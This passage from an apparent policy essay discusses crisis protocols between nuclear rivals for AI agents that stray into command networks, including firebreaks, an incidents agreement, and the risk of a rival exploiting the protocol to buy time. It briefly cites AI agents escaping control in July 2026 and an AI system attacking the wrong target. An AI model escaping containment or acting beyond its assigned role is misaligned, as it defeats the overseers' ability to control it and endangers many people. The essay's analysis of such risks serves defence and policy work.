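An automatic firebreak is also easier to hack than a physical disconnection, because it consists partly of software that an intruder might alter or deliberately trigger to block a genuine order. The European Leadership Network recommends several layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools away from any data or function outside their assigned role. It cites the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 as evidence that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough.

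### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), mainly with drones that meet a rival's forces in the air or at sea in mind. The agreement would set rules for such encounters, let countries share information about deployments in disputed areas, and provide for military consultations, perhaps with a hotline. One model is the Incidents at Sea agreement. Another is maritime prize law, which governed the wartime conduct of warships and privateers far from anyone who could give them orders.

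They prefer rules that a country would hurt itself by breaking. For example, every country might program its drones to fire only if fired upon, and announce this publicly. Nobody would then gain by shooting first at a drone. Outsiders could also see whether a drone obeyed, even though they could not read its code.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the think tank to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* calls the time for one "ripe". But an agreement of this kind fits drones better than intrusions, because two navies can watch a drone and argue about what it did, while only the victim can see an agent inside its own network. CNAS (2026) cites an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target as a case Washington and Beijing still need to discuss.

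A crisis protocol could still benefit from self-enforcing rules, such as bans on forging messages in a rival's name or lying over the crisis channel. A government that broke these rules would damage a line it may soon need. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts also want governments to give notice of military exercises that include cyber operations, modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. If an AI agent strayed during an exercise, the other side would at least know that an exercise was under way.

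Horowitz and Scharre note that prize law failed for submarines in the First World War because submarines that surfaced to comply became easy targets. A rule for AI agents would fail in the same way if obeying it meant that a government lost access to a target it badly wanted.

### Using the protocol to buy time

An attacker could exploit a protocol that calls for the victim of an intrusion to wait. Suppose Washington had ordered the intrusion to blind China before a strike. It could tell Beijing that a company had lost control of an AI agent and ask for another half hour, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Chinese planners would have to take this possibility seriously, and American planners would worry about the same deception by China.

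To limit the danger, the protocol should set short deadlines, with an immediate acknowledgement and a useful reply within 20 minutes. It should never require the victim to switch off a sensor, lower its defences or keep its leaders in a vulnerable place. While it waited, China could keep repairing its warning system and watching its radars. It would have to delay only a counterattack and an increase in nuclear alert. If the United States failed to stop the agent by the announced time, China would also have more reason to doubt the American explanation.

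Even with these safeguards, a clever attacker could actually withdraw the agent, send convincing records and strike anyway. China would then lose some missiles because it had waited, but it could still retaliate if enough of them survived. This is the best reply to the objection, though it is weaker for Pakistan than for the United States, because Pakistan has less time and less territory in which to hide its forces.

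### Whether leaders would follow it in a war

Leaders may drop the protocol once fighting begins. The 2024 CNAS report concedes that confidence-building measures do not prevent deliberate escalation, and that a violation during a crisis could even be used to justify it. If China had promised not to raise its alert level and then raised it, Washington might be more alarmed than if there had been no promise. Kier and colleagues doubt that any state would renounce cyberattacks on nuclear command if it was certain that a nuclear attack was coming and believed it could stop the attack.

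But the protocol is mainly for leaders who do not want a nuclear war and fear that one has started. They could still use it during a conventional war, when both governments would have strong reasons to keep a stray agent from being mistaken for a first strike. An agreement can also do some good even if it is broken. India and China had several agreements on their disputed border when their troops fought there in 2020, and the CNAS report suggests that the agreements' limits on weapons may explain why the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

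The parts of a crisis protocol that need a rival's cooperation are the most likely to fail in war. A government cannot make its enemy answer a message or stop an AI agent, but it can prevent its own software from counterattacking, make its officers check an alarm against a separate source, and refuse to launch on data from a compromised network. These steps protect it from its own mistakes even if the other side breaks its promises.
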